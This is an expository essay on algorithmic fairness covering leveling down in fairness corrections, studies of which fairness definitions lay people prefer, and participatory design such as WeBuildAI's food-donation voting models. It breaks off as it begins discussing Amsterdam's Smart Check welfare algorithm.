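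Because the lender and the borrower have different break-even points, a correction can benefit both. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) used the same credit data and the same 75 and 150 points, and added a loss of 50 points for a refusal. Its simulated lender lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, so it required at least an 83% chance of repayment. Lending to applicants just below that level lost a little money at first, but those who repaid became safer customers. When the lender gave some weight to the approval rate of the worse-off group, it approved more Black applicants and its later losses fell. When it instead aimed to equalize approval rates, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants, and the lost business outweighed the gain.

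Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender can look more accurate because its borrowers are worse off. In one simulation, repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's credit score, but defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell. But the lender's measured accuracy rose, because more of its later refusals were correct. So although Elzayn and Goldin linked better accuracy to less total unfairness, an auditor also needs to know why accuracy improved.

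A table of approvals and repayments would not show a decline in scores. The lender would need to follow borrowers after the loan, especially people near the cutoff, but it has refused many of them in the past. A small trial that lends to some of them and tracks their scores could reveal the harm before the lender changes its policy for everyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a reliable forecast of such outcomes could drop the fairness definition and aim for the largest improvement in the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would make 30 loans in B if the limit allowed it.

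### Equality by making people worse off

A lender can also meet a fairness definition by taking something away from the better-off group, which philosophers call leveling down. A lender using Rule 2, which approves 56 people in A and 28 in B, could reach demographic parity by cutting its approvals in A to 28. At least 20 people in A who would have repaid would lose their loans, and nobody in B would gain one.

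Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common correction methods encourage levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. To put numbers on their example, suppose it catches 70% of cases among Black patients and 90% among white patients. The hospital can raise the first figure by flagging more of the Black patients whose predictions are uncertain, which finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the figure reaches 80% before the false alarms become unacceptable. The hospital can then close the remaining gap only by flagging fewer white patients, until the system catches 80% of their cases too. This last step misses ten more of every hundred cancers among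 white patients and helps no Black patient.

Fairness corrections can make people worse off because most group definitions require two numbers to be equal without setting how high they should be. A lender that approves nobody satisfies demographic parity. Developers usually look for the most accurate system that keeps the gap between groups below some limit. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change uncertain cases in both groups, upward in one and downward in the other. Bringing the worse-off group all the way up would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

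Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the correction achieved parity by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove leveling down, since the losses may have been necessary for the gains. Developers normally report only the size of the gap between groups, which isn't enough to show whether leveling down occurred. Reporting each group's results before and after the correction would at least show whose results got worse.

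As an alternative, they propose minimum standards, such as requiring a system to detect at least a certain share of cancers in every group. Making one group worse off does not help meet such a standard. They tested the idea on American census data, using a system that predicts who has a high income. A standard correction for demographic parity raised the share of women predicted to have high incomes and lowered the share of men. Setting a minimum share instead raised the women's share to match the men's without lowering the men's. This approach was less accurate than the standard correction for the same degree of equality.

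A minimum helps people only if they benefit from more of what it guarantees. If a regulator required the lender to approve at least 56% of every group, A would lose nothing, but B's average score would still fall by at least 16.5 points. A minimum true positive rate of 80% would be safer, since Rule 2 already meets it.

### Can leveling down be right?

Some egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself. On this view, leveling down improves the world in one respect because it reduces inequality. The usual objection is that an outcome cannot be better in any way if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can see some good in leveling down and still oppose it overall.

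Making cancer detection less accurate for some patients to achieve equality seems hard to justify, because a correct prediction for one patient takes nothing from another. The case for equality is stronger where an advantage is itself unfair. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite American college sports, where men's teams have long received far more money than women's. Most colleges could not afford to raise every team to that level, so equality may require cutting the men's funding, but that money can go to the women's teams.

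The reason for leveling down matters too. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public pools rather than integrate them, and the Supreme Court allowed this in 1971. Neither Black nor white residents could then use the pools, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licenses during a legal dispute over whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support, and the county meant it to be temporary. A developer could similarly make a system worse for white patients to stop a hospital from using it until it works for Black patients too.

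Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify leveling down, but find that developers rarely offer any. The egalitarian reply is therefore a poor defense of most software corrections, where developers worsened one group's results because that was the easiest way to close a gap and did not weigh the loss against the value of equality.

### How often corrections backfire

In systems that work from tables of records, corrections seem to help one group and harm another more often than they purely level down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight correction methods on 44 tasks, such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. Depending on the method, the share of the disadvantaged group predicted to have the favorable outcome rose strongly in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the privileged group's share fell strongly in 31.3% to 62.5%.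 Earlier research on image recognition had found worse results, with most methods lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. Its members still benefited, the privileged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they corrected everyone's predictions. The total share of favorable predictions rose by only about one percentage point, which suggests many of the privileged group's losses were avoidable.

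Some methods do cause pure leveling down, which makes groups worse off without helping any. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a correction for equalized odds that lowered the results of every subgroup by a similar amount. Giving all groups the same error rates may require lowering performance for everyone to the level the system can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

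In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested one popular method in eight settings. The method, from the Fairlearn toolkit, leaves a trained model unchanged and sets a separate cutoff for each group. Narla applied it to two or three kinds of model in each setting, for a total of 21 cases, and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares of positive predictions. The table gives the results of correcting gradient boosting models for demographic parity.

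| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Income | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, without race as an input | Race | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| Health care needs | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| School results in mathematics | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
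| Default on consumer loans | Income | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Default on agricultural loans | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

In 14 of the 21 cases, the gap had been above 20 points, and the correction narrowed it in 9 of them. In four cases the gap had been below 5 points, and the correction widened it in three. The other three cases, all from the health data, started with gaps between 5 and 20 points, and the correction narrowed two of them. Narla concludes that developers should measure the gap before they try to correct it.

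The five failures among the large gaps seem to result more from measurement than from the method. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a few people could determine the whole gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The remaining failure disappeared when the cutoffs came from data the model had not been trained on. The finding about small gaps is weaker because it rests on four cases from two sets of loan data.

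In this study, "harm" means a wider gap between groups, but results can get worse even when the gap narrows. Before the correction, the gradient boosting model for consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards it predicted default for about 40% of people in every income group, up from under 4%, so the two rates were almost equal. Only 20% of all borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away far more poor borrowers than before, even though both the ratio and the gap had improved. The method also changed the balance between missed defaults and false alarms, so the fairness requirement may not explain the whole increase. Whatever its cause, the increase is visible in the rates for each income group.

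A similar problem has arisen in Meta's system for delivering ads. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a US government case about discrimination in housing ads and agreed to bring the mix of race and sex among the people who see each ad closer to the mix among those eligible to see it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of identical ads run with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the disparity but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an ad with the same budget reached fewer people.

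The settlement measures compliance by how often an ad appears, not how many people see it, so Meta could improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. Counting the individuals reached in each group would have exposed this. The outside reviewer who checks compliance also receives no information about costs. When Imana and colleagues instead divided an ad's budget between groups, the ad reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system and cost advertisers less.

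Such figures can show that people lost something, but not how much it matters to them. In Liu and colleagues' model, an applicant with an even chance of repaying can expect to lose 37.5 credit-score points by taking a loan. She might still want the loan to keep a business open, and consider a refusal the greater harm.

People can also object that a correction misses the point of their complaint. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an American student whose school kept her out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She sued and won, and the school district responded by leaving the program, so no student could join. This treated all students equally but didn't give her the membership she had asked for. Computer scientists had little contact with the people affected when they built most fairness methods, so they had few chances to hear such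 objections before the methods were used.

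## Since 2019: which definitions people choose when asked

People affected by a decision may want a different definition of fairness from the one its designers chose. Narayanan (2018), in *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, a tutorial at what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a main venue of the field, argued that the search for one true definition was unfruitful because "technical considerations cannot adjudicate moral debates". Part of the argument was that stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in a decision, care about different parts of the same table. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS allow at least three readings:

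| Who might ask | Question | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge | What share of people with a medium or high score were arrested again? | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| A defendant who will not reoffend | What share of people with no new arrest had a medium or high score? | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| A member of the public | What share of all defendants had a medium or high score? | 58.8% | 34.8% |

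Northpointe's defense rested on the first comparison and ProPublica's complaint on the second, which matters most to the people the system makes decisions about. The third shows whether the flagged group is balanced. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) suggests that an imbalance of this kind may be the disparity most visible to the public, because people can count who is in jail but can't observe what those prisoners would have done if released.

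Decision subjects have different interests. A defendant who will reoffend also wants to go home, and may care more about the third row than the second. In hiring, error rates can affect people's choices before they apply. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* points out that if an employer hires skilled women less often than skilled men, women have less reason to pay for training or to apply.

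*Value Cards* (2020), a toolkit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, assigns students these interests as roles. Defendants argue for fewer false positives, community members for fewer false negatives, and fairness advocates for a smaller gap between Black and white defendants. Only the advocates ask for equality, since a defendant wants a low false positive rate and gains nothing if a court closes the gap by flagging more innocent people from the other group.

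These roles are guesses about what people in each position would want. Several teams of researchers have tested such guesses by asking people directly.

### Experiments on crime, cancer and loans

For *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 people to judge predictions of crime and 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. Participants chose which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why.

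The researchers inferred each participant's definition from which algorithm they called more discriminatory, so nobody had to choose a definition by name. Suppose that four of the five people in group A will reoffend, and one of the five in group B. Algorithm 1 flags three of A's reoffenders, along with B's reoffender and one other person in B. Algorithm 2 flags everyone in A and the same two people in B. Both algorithms make two mistakes. A participant who compares only the flags will call Algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it flags 100% of A and 40% of B, while Algorithm 1 flags 60% and 40%. A participant who compares missed reoffenders will call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory, because it misses one in A and none in B, while Algorithm 2 misses none.

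In simulations, identifying a person's definition of fairness took at least 600 questions chosen at random from the 9,262 possible. Srivastava and colleagues therefore used a program that chose each question based on earlier answers, which reduced the number to at most 20. The table shows the share of participants whom the program matched to each definition with a likelihood above 80%.

| Best-fitting definition | Crime | Skin cancer |
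|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

Demographic parity best matched participants' choices in both the crime and medical scenarios. The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates in the first and equal accuracy in the second. One typical participant objected that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", but did not mention who actually reoffended.

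Comparing flags is also the easiest way to answer, so the result could reflect a wish to save effort as much as moral belief. To check, Srivastava and colleagues calculated the gap under each definition and showed it to 20 people per scenario. Demographic parity still fitted the answers of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. The test was small, but it leaves the cancer finding in doubt.

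The four options also left out equal false positive rates, the measure behind ProPublica's complaint. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with that measure in a further experiment, they could no longer confidently match most participants with any definition. This suggests that participants had not chosen demographic parity merely because their preferred definition was missing.

A separate survey asked which of three systems would be morally better to use:

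| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| System 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| System 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, when the system would diagnose skin cancer rather than predict the severity of flu, and when it would help set jail time rather than bail. System 3 is a case of leveling down because it is less accurate than System 1 for both women and men. So people who judge discrimination by comparing predictions may still prefer an unequal system when a mistake could be fatal.

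*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments on how to allocate loans between individuals, which also tested whether people's views changed when they learned the applicants' race. The experiments tested three definitions of fairness. The first requires similar applicants to have similar chances. The second forbids the lender to favor a worse applicant over a better one, but allows it to give the better one the loan every time. The third is "calibrated fairness". If a lender has one loan and two applicants, and there is a 75% chance that the first is the better choice, this definition gives the first a 75% chance of the loan and the second a 25% chance.

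People tended to prefer calibrated fairness, and their answers also gave some support to affirmative action. Calibrated fairness differs from calibration within groups, which concerns whether scores are accurate, not how to divide loans. A lender could have perfectly calibrated scores and still give the stronger applicant the loan every time.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because neither team offered the definition that the other team's participants preferred. Srivastava and colleagues showed people everyone's true outcome and asked them to spot discrimination between groups, while Saxena and colleagues asked how to treat individual applicants fairly. A person could consistently want a lender to divide loans in proportion to merit and still distrust an algorithm that flags only Black women.

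The answers did not affect the participants in either experiment. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have answered differently if an algorithm were going to judge them. The experiments therefore cannot show whether judges and defendants disagree in the way Narayanan described.

### Politics and experience

Some evidence on stakes comes from research into whether people consider an algorithm fair at all. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Mechanical Turk workers judged an algorithm for awarding them a special qualification. Workers thought the algorithm less fair if it decided against them, and this effect was stronger among women and less educated people.

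Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 329 Americans about a program like COMPAS that helps judges set bail. Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant, on a scale from 1 to 7. They considered the current charge and adult criminal record largely fair, juvenile offenses less so, and age, sex and race unfair.

Political views were the strongest predictor of these ratings. The average rating rose 0.24 points with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, or about one point from end to end. The researchers link this to how Americans explain crime, since conservatives tend to point to individual responsibility and liberals to social conditions. But people of all political views ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, so they disagreed mostly about how acceptable such information was in general.

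Age, sex, race and education did not predict the average fairness rating, though men rated the use of race slightly fairer than other respondents did, and white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies slightly less fair. An earlier study that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite found 21 of 4,536 possible links between such traits and fairness ratings across six kinds of decision.

Direct experience was linked to people's ratings in one respect. Those who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanors 0.70 points lower. They made up only 15% of the sample, even though the researchers had searched for people with experience of the justice system. The survey can't show that attending a hearing changed anyone's mind, because people who attend one may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

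All of this concerns which information a program may use. Politics might matter less when people choose between definitions such as predictive parity and equal opportunity. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant political difference in their crime scenario, where demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. However, only 19% of participants were conservative, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

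### Twenty-six people assess a credit model

The most detailed study so far, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), gave people without AI training much more freedom. The researchers recruited 30 people through social media and university channels and met each for nearly two hours. Participants examined a model that classified bank customers as good or bad credit risks. The model was built from a well-known German dataset of 1,000 people, used 20 facts about each customer, and correctly classified 76% of the 200 customers shown.

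Participants first chose and ranked the features, such as gender or age, on which the model should treat people fairly. Next, they picked a fairness measure for each feature and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. They could describe their own measure or choose from eight standard ones, which came with explanations, charts and notes on strengths and weaknesses. Finally, they could change their ranking. They explained their thinking aloud throughout.

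The results cover 26 of the 30 participants. The other four judged fairness by whether the model used the right information to estimate a person's ability to repay. Luo and colleagues left them out because they were not comparing the model's results for different people. But the four participants' view is a serious position in the debate, close to Corbett-Davies and Goel's preference for accurate risk estimates and a single cutoff. It should count as one answer to what laypeople want.

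The 26 people were concerned about far more than the legally protected traits. They chose six features each on average, and the amount of credit was the only feature nobody chose. Gender and being a foreign worker each had 21 votes, and age had 20. Next came whether the customer had a registered telephone (15), the number of dependents (12) and the purpose of the loan (10). According to Luo and colleagues, experts who use this dataset often check only age, gender and foreign-worker status.

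Some participants were interested in telephones because they thought a phone had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and one called considering it "just nonsense". Others did not want a bank to judge whether one purpose for a loan was better than another. Both groups were objecting to arbitrary treatment, which can harm people who do not belong to a protected group.

Altogether, the participants matched features with measures 128 times:

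| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get the same result) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Nobody chose demographic parity, although experts often use it. Predictive parity, which Narayanan describes as the decision-maker's measure, was almost as unpopular. This fits the idea that potential borrowers look at the table differently from lenders, but Luo and colleagues did not give lenders the task.

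Twenty people used different measures for different features, and six used the same one throughout. For the foreign worker feature, the most common choice was equalized odds, because participants wanted equal treatment of good and bad credit risks. For the dependents feature, some preferred conditional statistical parity, which let them compare people with similar savings or salaries. Luo and colleagues contrast this with a study by Cheng and colleagues (2021) on predicting child maltreatment, in which participants tended to use the same measure for every protected trait. Those participants, who included parents and social workers, had only three group measures to choose from, so they had less opportunity to vary their answers.

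The list of options also helps to explain why demographic parity did so well in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, while no one chose it in Luo and colleagues' credit study. The experiment had no measure of how an individual would fare with a different trait, and such measures were popular in the credit study. Participants in the experiment also made quick comparisons, whereas people in the credit study read about the weaknesses of each measure before they chose, which may have put them off demographic parity. However, 18 choices in the credit study went to conditional statistical parity, which is demographic parity among people who are alike in relevant respects, so the contrast between the two studies is not complete.

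Counterfactual fairness, the most popular measure, was weaker in Luo and colleagues' tool than its name implies. The tool changed one feature and left the rest of the person's record alone, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition also changes everything that feature affects. In Kusner and colleagues' example, an insurer charges more for red cars. It would pass the tool's test, because changing a driver's race but not the car leaves the price the same. A lender could pass the test for gender by removing gender from its model. Participants who chose this measure to remove the influence of an irrelevant feature might not have been satisfied with this weaker test.

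The participants set strict limits on unfairness. Their average tolerance was 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. These percentages mean different things for different measures, and some limits would be hard to check in small groups, where one decision can change a rate by more than the limit. Many of the participants' demands could also conflict, because correcting for one feature can widen the gap for another.

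The sample limits how far these findings extend. Of the 30 participants, 19 were in their twenties, 29 had a university degree, and 14 had applied for a loan before. Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the model would classify them, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favors them. This made the judgments more impartial but also removed the personal stake that Narayanan's argument is about.

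### Do people understand the measures?

Luo and colleagues report that all participants understood the measures and completed the tasks without help choosing. Their evidence is what participants said aloud, and some of those remarks cast some doubt on that claim. One participant expected a model that met either counterfactual fairness or consistency to meet the other too. It might not, because a lender that ignores gender can still treat nearly identical applicants differently if it uses a sharp cutoff. Another chose equalized odds because applicants should have the same chance "regardless good credit or bad credit", which could just as well describe demographic parity.

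Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in a larger study, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built a dashboard for checking a program that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard displayed four measures, including demographic parity and a what-if test like the one in the credit study, and combined them into an overall fairness score. They invented the records of 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language, so they knew the right answers. They recruited 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers online.

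Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that fared worst on a trait of their choice. Fourteen gave unclear answers, such as "gender" when the answer was women, and 14 were wrong. Most participants did poorly on a nine-question test of how the measures and the dashboard worked, with a median score of 39.6% before they used the dashboard for its main tasks and 43.2% afterward. Participants who spent longer on the task were better at finding the worst-off group, but those who scored well on the test were not.

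People also judged their own understanding poorly. Their self-rated understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores, but 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness measures. That familiarity had little connection with the scores. Despite their professional experience, HR employees did no better than job seekers.

Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can notice a bias without knowing what the measures mean. The dashboard listed the groups with the worst scores, so finding a bias took little more than reading the screen. Choosing between measures is harder because it requires knowing how each would affect the people concerned.

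The low scores do not show that Luo and colleagues' participants were equally confused. Verheyden and colleagues' participants spent only about 17 minutes on the main tasks and worked alone online, with no researcher to ask. Questions involving the dashboard's overall score accounted for 72% of the marks, and only 16% were explicitly for the definitions of the measures. Someone could understand demographic parity and still lose marks for not knowing how the dashboard combined it with the other three measures. Even so, the test results are a reason not to accept confident explanations as proof of understanding, and the credit study had no comparable test.

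### How much weight the answers deserve

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises a more basic objection. Researchers who run such surveys usually say they only describe what people think, but if they use the answers to decide which definition is best, they assume that people judge fairness well. Srivastava and colleagues take this step when they argue that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the context. A majority can share a prejudice, and Luo and colleagues accept that adopting the most popular choices would not protect anyone from it.

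The answers may also be unstable. Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of people in one study, while nobody chose it in another, and much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. In the credit study, 10 of the 26 participants changed their priorities before the session ended, so a designer might reasonably doubt which answer to follow.

However, most of those changes were small. Nine people reordered their lists, eight of them by moving a single feature, and the tenth replaced credit history with age. They usually explained that one feature was less relevant to credit than they had first thought. This looks more like learning than random answers, although nobody asked the same people again weeks later.

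If laypeople were ignored, the decision would fall to experts, who are not neutral. Luo and colleagues write that specialists tend to use measures that are popular and easy to calculate, sometimes reuse whatever their organization chose last time, and report difficulty deciding which features to protect. Nearly half of the studies on correcting unfairness rely on a single measure. If technical knowledge cannot settle the moral question, as Narayanan argued, experts also need to justify their choices, and with a stronger reason than convenience.

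Some questions about fairness require more understanding than others. Without knowing any statistics, a borrower can object to a telephone number affecting a loan, or say whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a loan that ends in default. But choosing between Rule 1 and Rule 2 in the loan example requires understanding their consequences. Someone might favor equal error rates without realizing that equalizing them would cause ten more defaults in group B, each of which lowers a borrower's credit score.

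For choices of that kind, Verheyden and colleagues recommend short checks during the task, such as asking whether the fairness score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. They would also combine opinions into a policy by giving more weight to people who understand the measures. The checks could lead to better explanations for everyone. The weighting is riskier because it could discount the opinion of someone who fails a question about a dashboard but may know better than the other participants how a refused loan affects a family.

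## Since 2019: giving affected people a part in the decision

A designer who surveys people about fairness can still ignore their answers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead turned each person's judgments into a small model and had the models vote on every decision, so people's answers directly affected the outcome. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops, schools and caterers to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations.

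Employees called dispatchers chose which organization got each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. They often picked whichever organization was convenient, so 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighborhoods could require longer drives. The stakeholders had to decide how to weigh need against distance. Definitions of fairness based on error rates did not apply, because nobody was predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

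### From pairs of cases to votes

The 23 participants were three employees, eight recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. Stakeholders had said in earlier interviews what they thought a fair choice should depend on. The researchers kept the factors that came up most often and for which reliable data existed, including travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient, and the number of weeks since it last received food.

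Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organizations and chose which one in each pair should get the food. From these choices, a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor:

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

The method assumes that people usually choose the organization with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the scores are further apart. Suppose someone's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty rate of 0.1 scores −0.1. A distant pantry with a travel time of 0.7 and a poverty rate of 0.8 scores 1.0, so this person's model would send the food there.

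Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. They later compared their two models without knowing which was which. Of the 15 who completed this step, 10 preferred the fitted model. For 14 participants, each tested on 50 new pairs, the fitted models matched their choices 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten rules 78%. One fitted model matched only 56% of its participant's choices, when guessing would match about 50%.

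The two methods could also bring out different values in the same person. One employee stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons. Another participant rejected a fitted model that had matched 90% of his choices, because he trusted principles more than his own case-by-case answers.

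When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the organizations that could take it. The program combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method in which first place among m options earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none. A dispatcher sees the 12 options with the most points, along with how each stakeholder group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

### Who gets how many votes

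All but one of the participants asked about voting power thought it should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave employees 46% of the vote, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's members shared its votes equally, so one employee's model counted about five times as much as one recipient organization's.

A small example shows how much these weights can matter. Suppose a load of bread could go to three places:

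- Near, a pantry 10 minutes away in a well-off neighborhood, which got food last week
- Poorest, a pantry 25 minutes away in the city's poorest neighborhood, which got food two weeks ago
- Longest wait, a shelter 40 minutes away in an average neighborhood, which has had nothing for 12 weeks

The employees rank the shelter (Longest wait) first because of its wait, then put Near ahead of Poorest because the drive is shorter. The recipient organizations rank by poverty, in the order Poorest, Longest wait, Near. The volunteers rank by driving time, in the order Near, Poorest, Longest wait. Each vote gives two points to its first choice and one to its second.

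| Votes for employees, recipients and volunteers | Near | Poorest | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 30 | 100 | 90 | **110** |
| 30, 40, 30 | 90 | **110** | 100 |
| 30, 30, 40 | **110** | 100 | 90 |

Moving ten votes from one group to another changes the winner, even if nobody changes their mind. If the groups have equal votes, all three places tie. If they have the study's weights, with donors left out, the shelter wins easily.

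The list of options also affects the result. In the first row, the shelter wins. If Near is closed that day, the recipients and volunteers both prefer Poorest to the shelter, so Poorest wins by 60 votes to 40. Someone has to choose the options and set the weights before the vote can combine people's values. Whoever chooses the options can affect the result as much as whoever sets the weights.

### What the votes would have changed

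Lee and colleagues ran the voting models on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate around the recipient | 18.3% | 21.6% |
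| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. The more even spread is weak evidence for voting, because picking recipients at random spread the food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, since a random choice would not favor them. The simulation also included only some of the dispatchers' constraints. It ruled out organizations that were closed or could not take the type of food, but it did not account for the dispatchers' need to reach someone by phone who would accept the donation.

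The people who ate the food had no vote, and pantry employees spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

The nonprofit's dispatchers now use a tool that grew out of research with Lee. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the platform, says in *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* that the tool first removes organizations that are closed or cannot take the food, then favors those that are close or have waited a long time. Food Rescue Hero does not mention a vote by stakeholders. It left out data on food insecurity because some of the areas it serves have none. Distance and waiting time are the factors that employees weighted most heavily in 2019. One volunteer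 in the study lost some trust in the nonprofit because its employees gave so little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

### Consultation as cover

Most projects give participants less influence than WeBuildAI did. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Most projects asked stakeholders about particular details of a system but did not let them make the key design decisions. The people who commissioned the system therefore still decide questions such as whether to build it and for what purpose.

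Delgado and colleagues suggest asking why a project wants participation, who takes part and what is "on the table". WeBuildAI does well on some of these questions, because participants' models directly produced the rankings. But the nonprofit had already decided it wanted an algorithm, and the researchers drew up the final list of factors. Delgado and colleagues also found that projects short of time or money often used other people or algorithms as stand-ins for stakeholders. WeBuildAI used both. Pantry employees represented their clients, and fitted models represented everyone who voted.

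In 37 projects examined in *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly recruited people who would use the system or who produced and labeled its data. People the system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants or defendants, took part less often.

Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only choose among options that someone else has prepared. Mona Sloane and colleagues make the harsher charge of "participation washing", in which, as Kim and colleagues summarize it, designers benefit at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions that nobody made democratically. In WeBuildAI, eight participants came to see the nonprofit more favorably, some because they had learned how hard its choices were. Such goodwill is reasonable if people have had real influence, but a consultation that changed nothing might produce it too,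 which makes participation washing a realistic worry.

Defenders of limited participation have two main answers. The researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed wanted to give people more power but were limited by deadlines and budgets, so the realistic alternative may have been no participation at all. Lee and colleagues add that even indirect advice corrects false assumptions. For instance, employees of 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many gave as much weight to need.

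These answers show that advice can improve a system, but they do not help people who think the system should not exist, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. That year, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes it.

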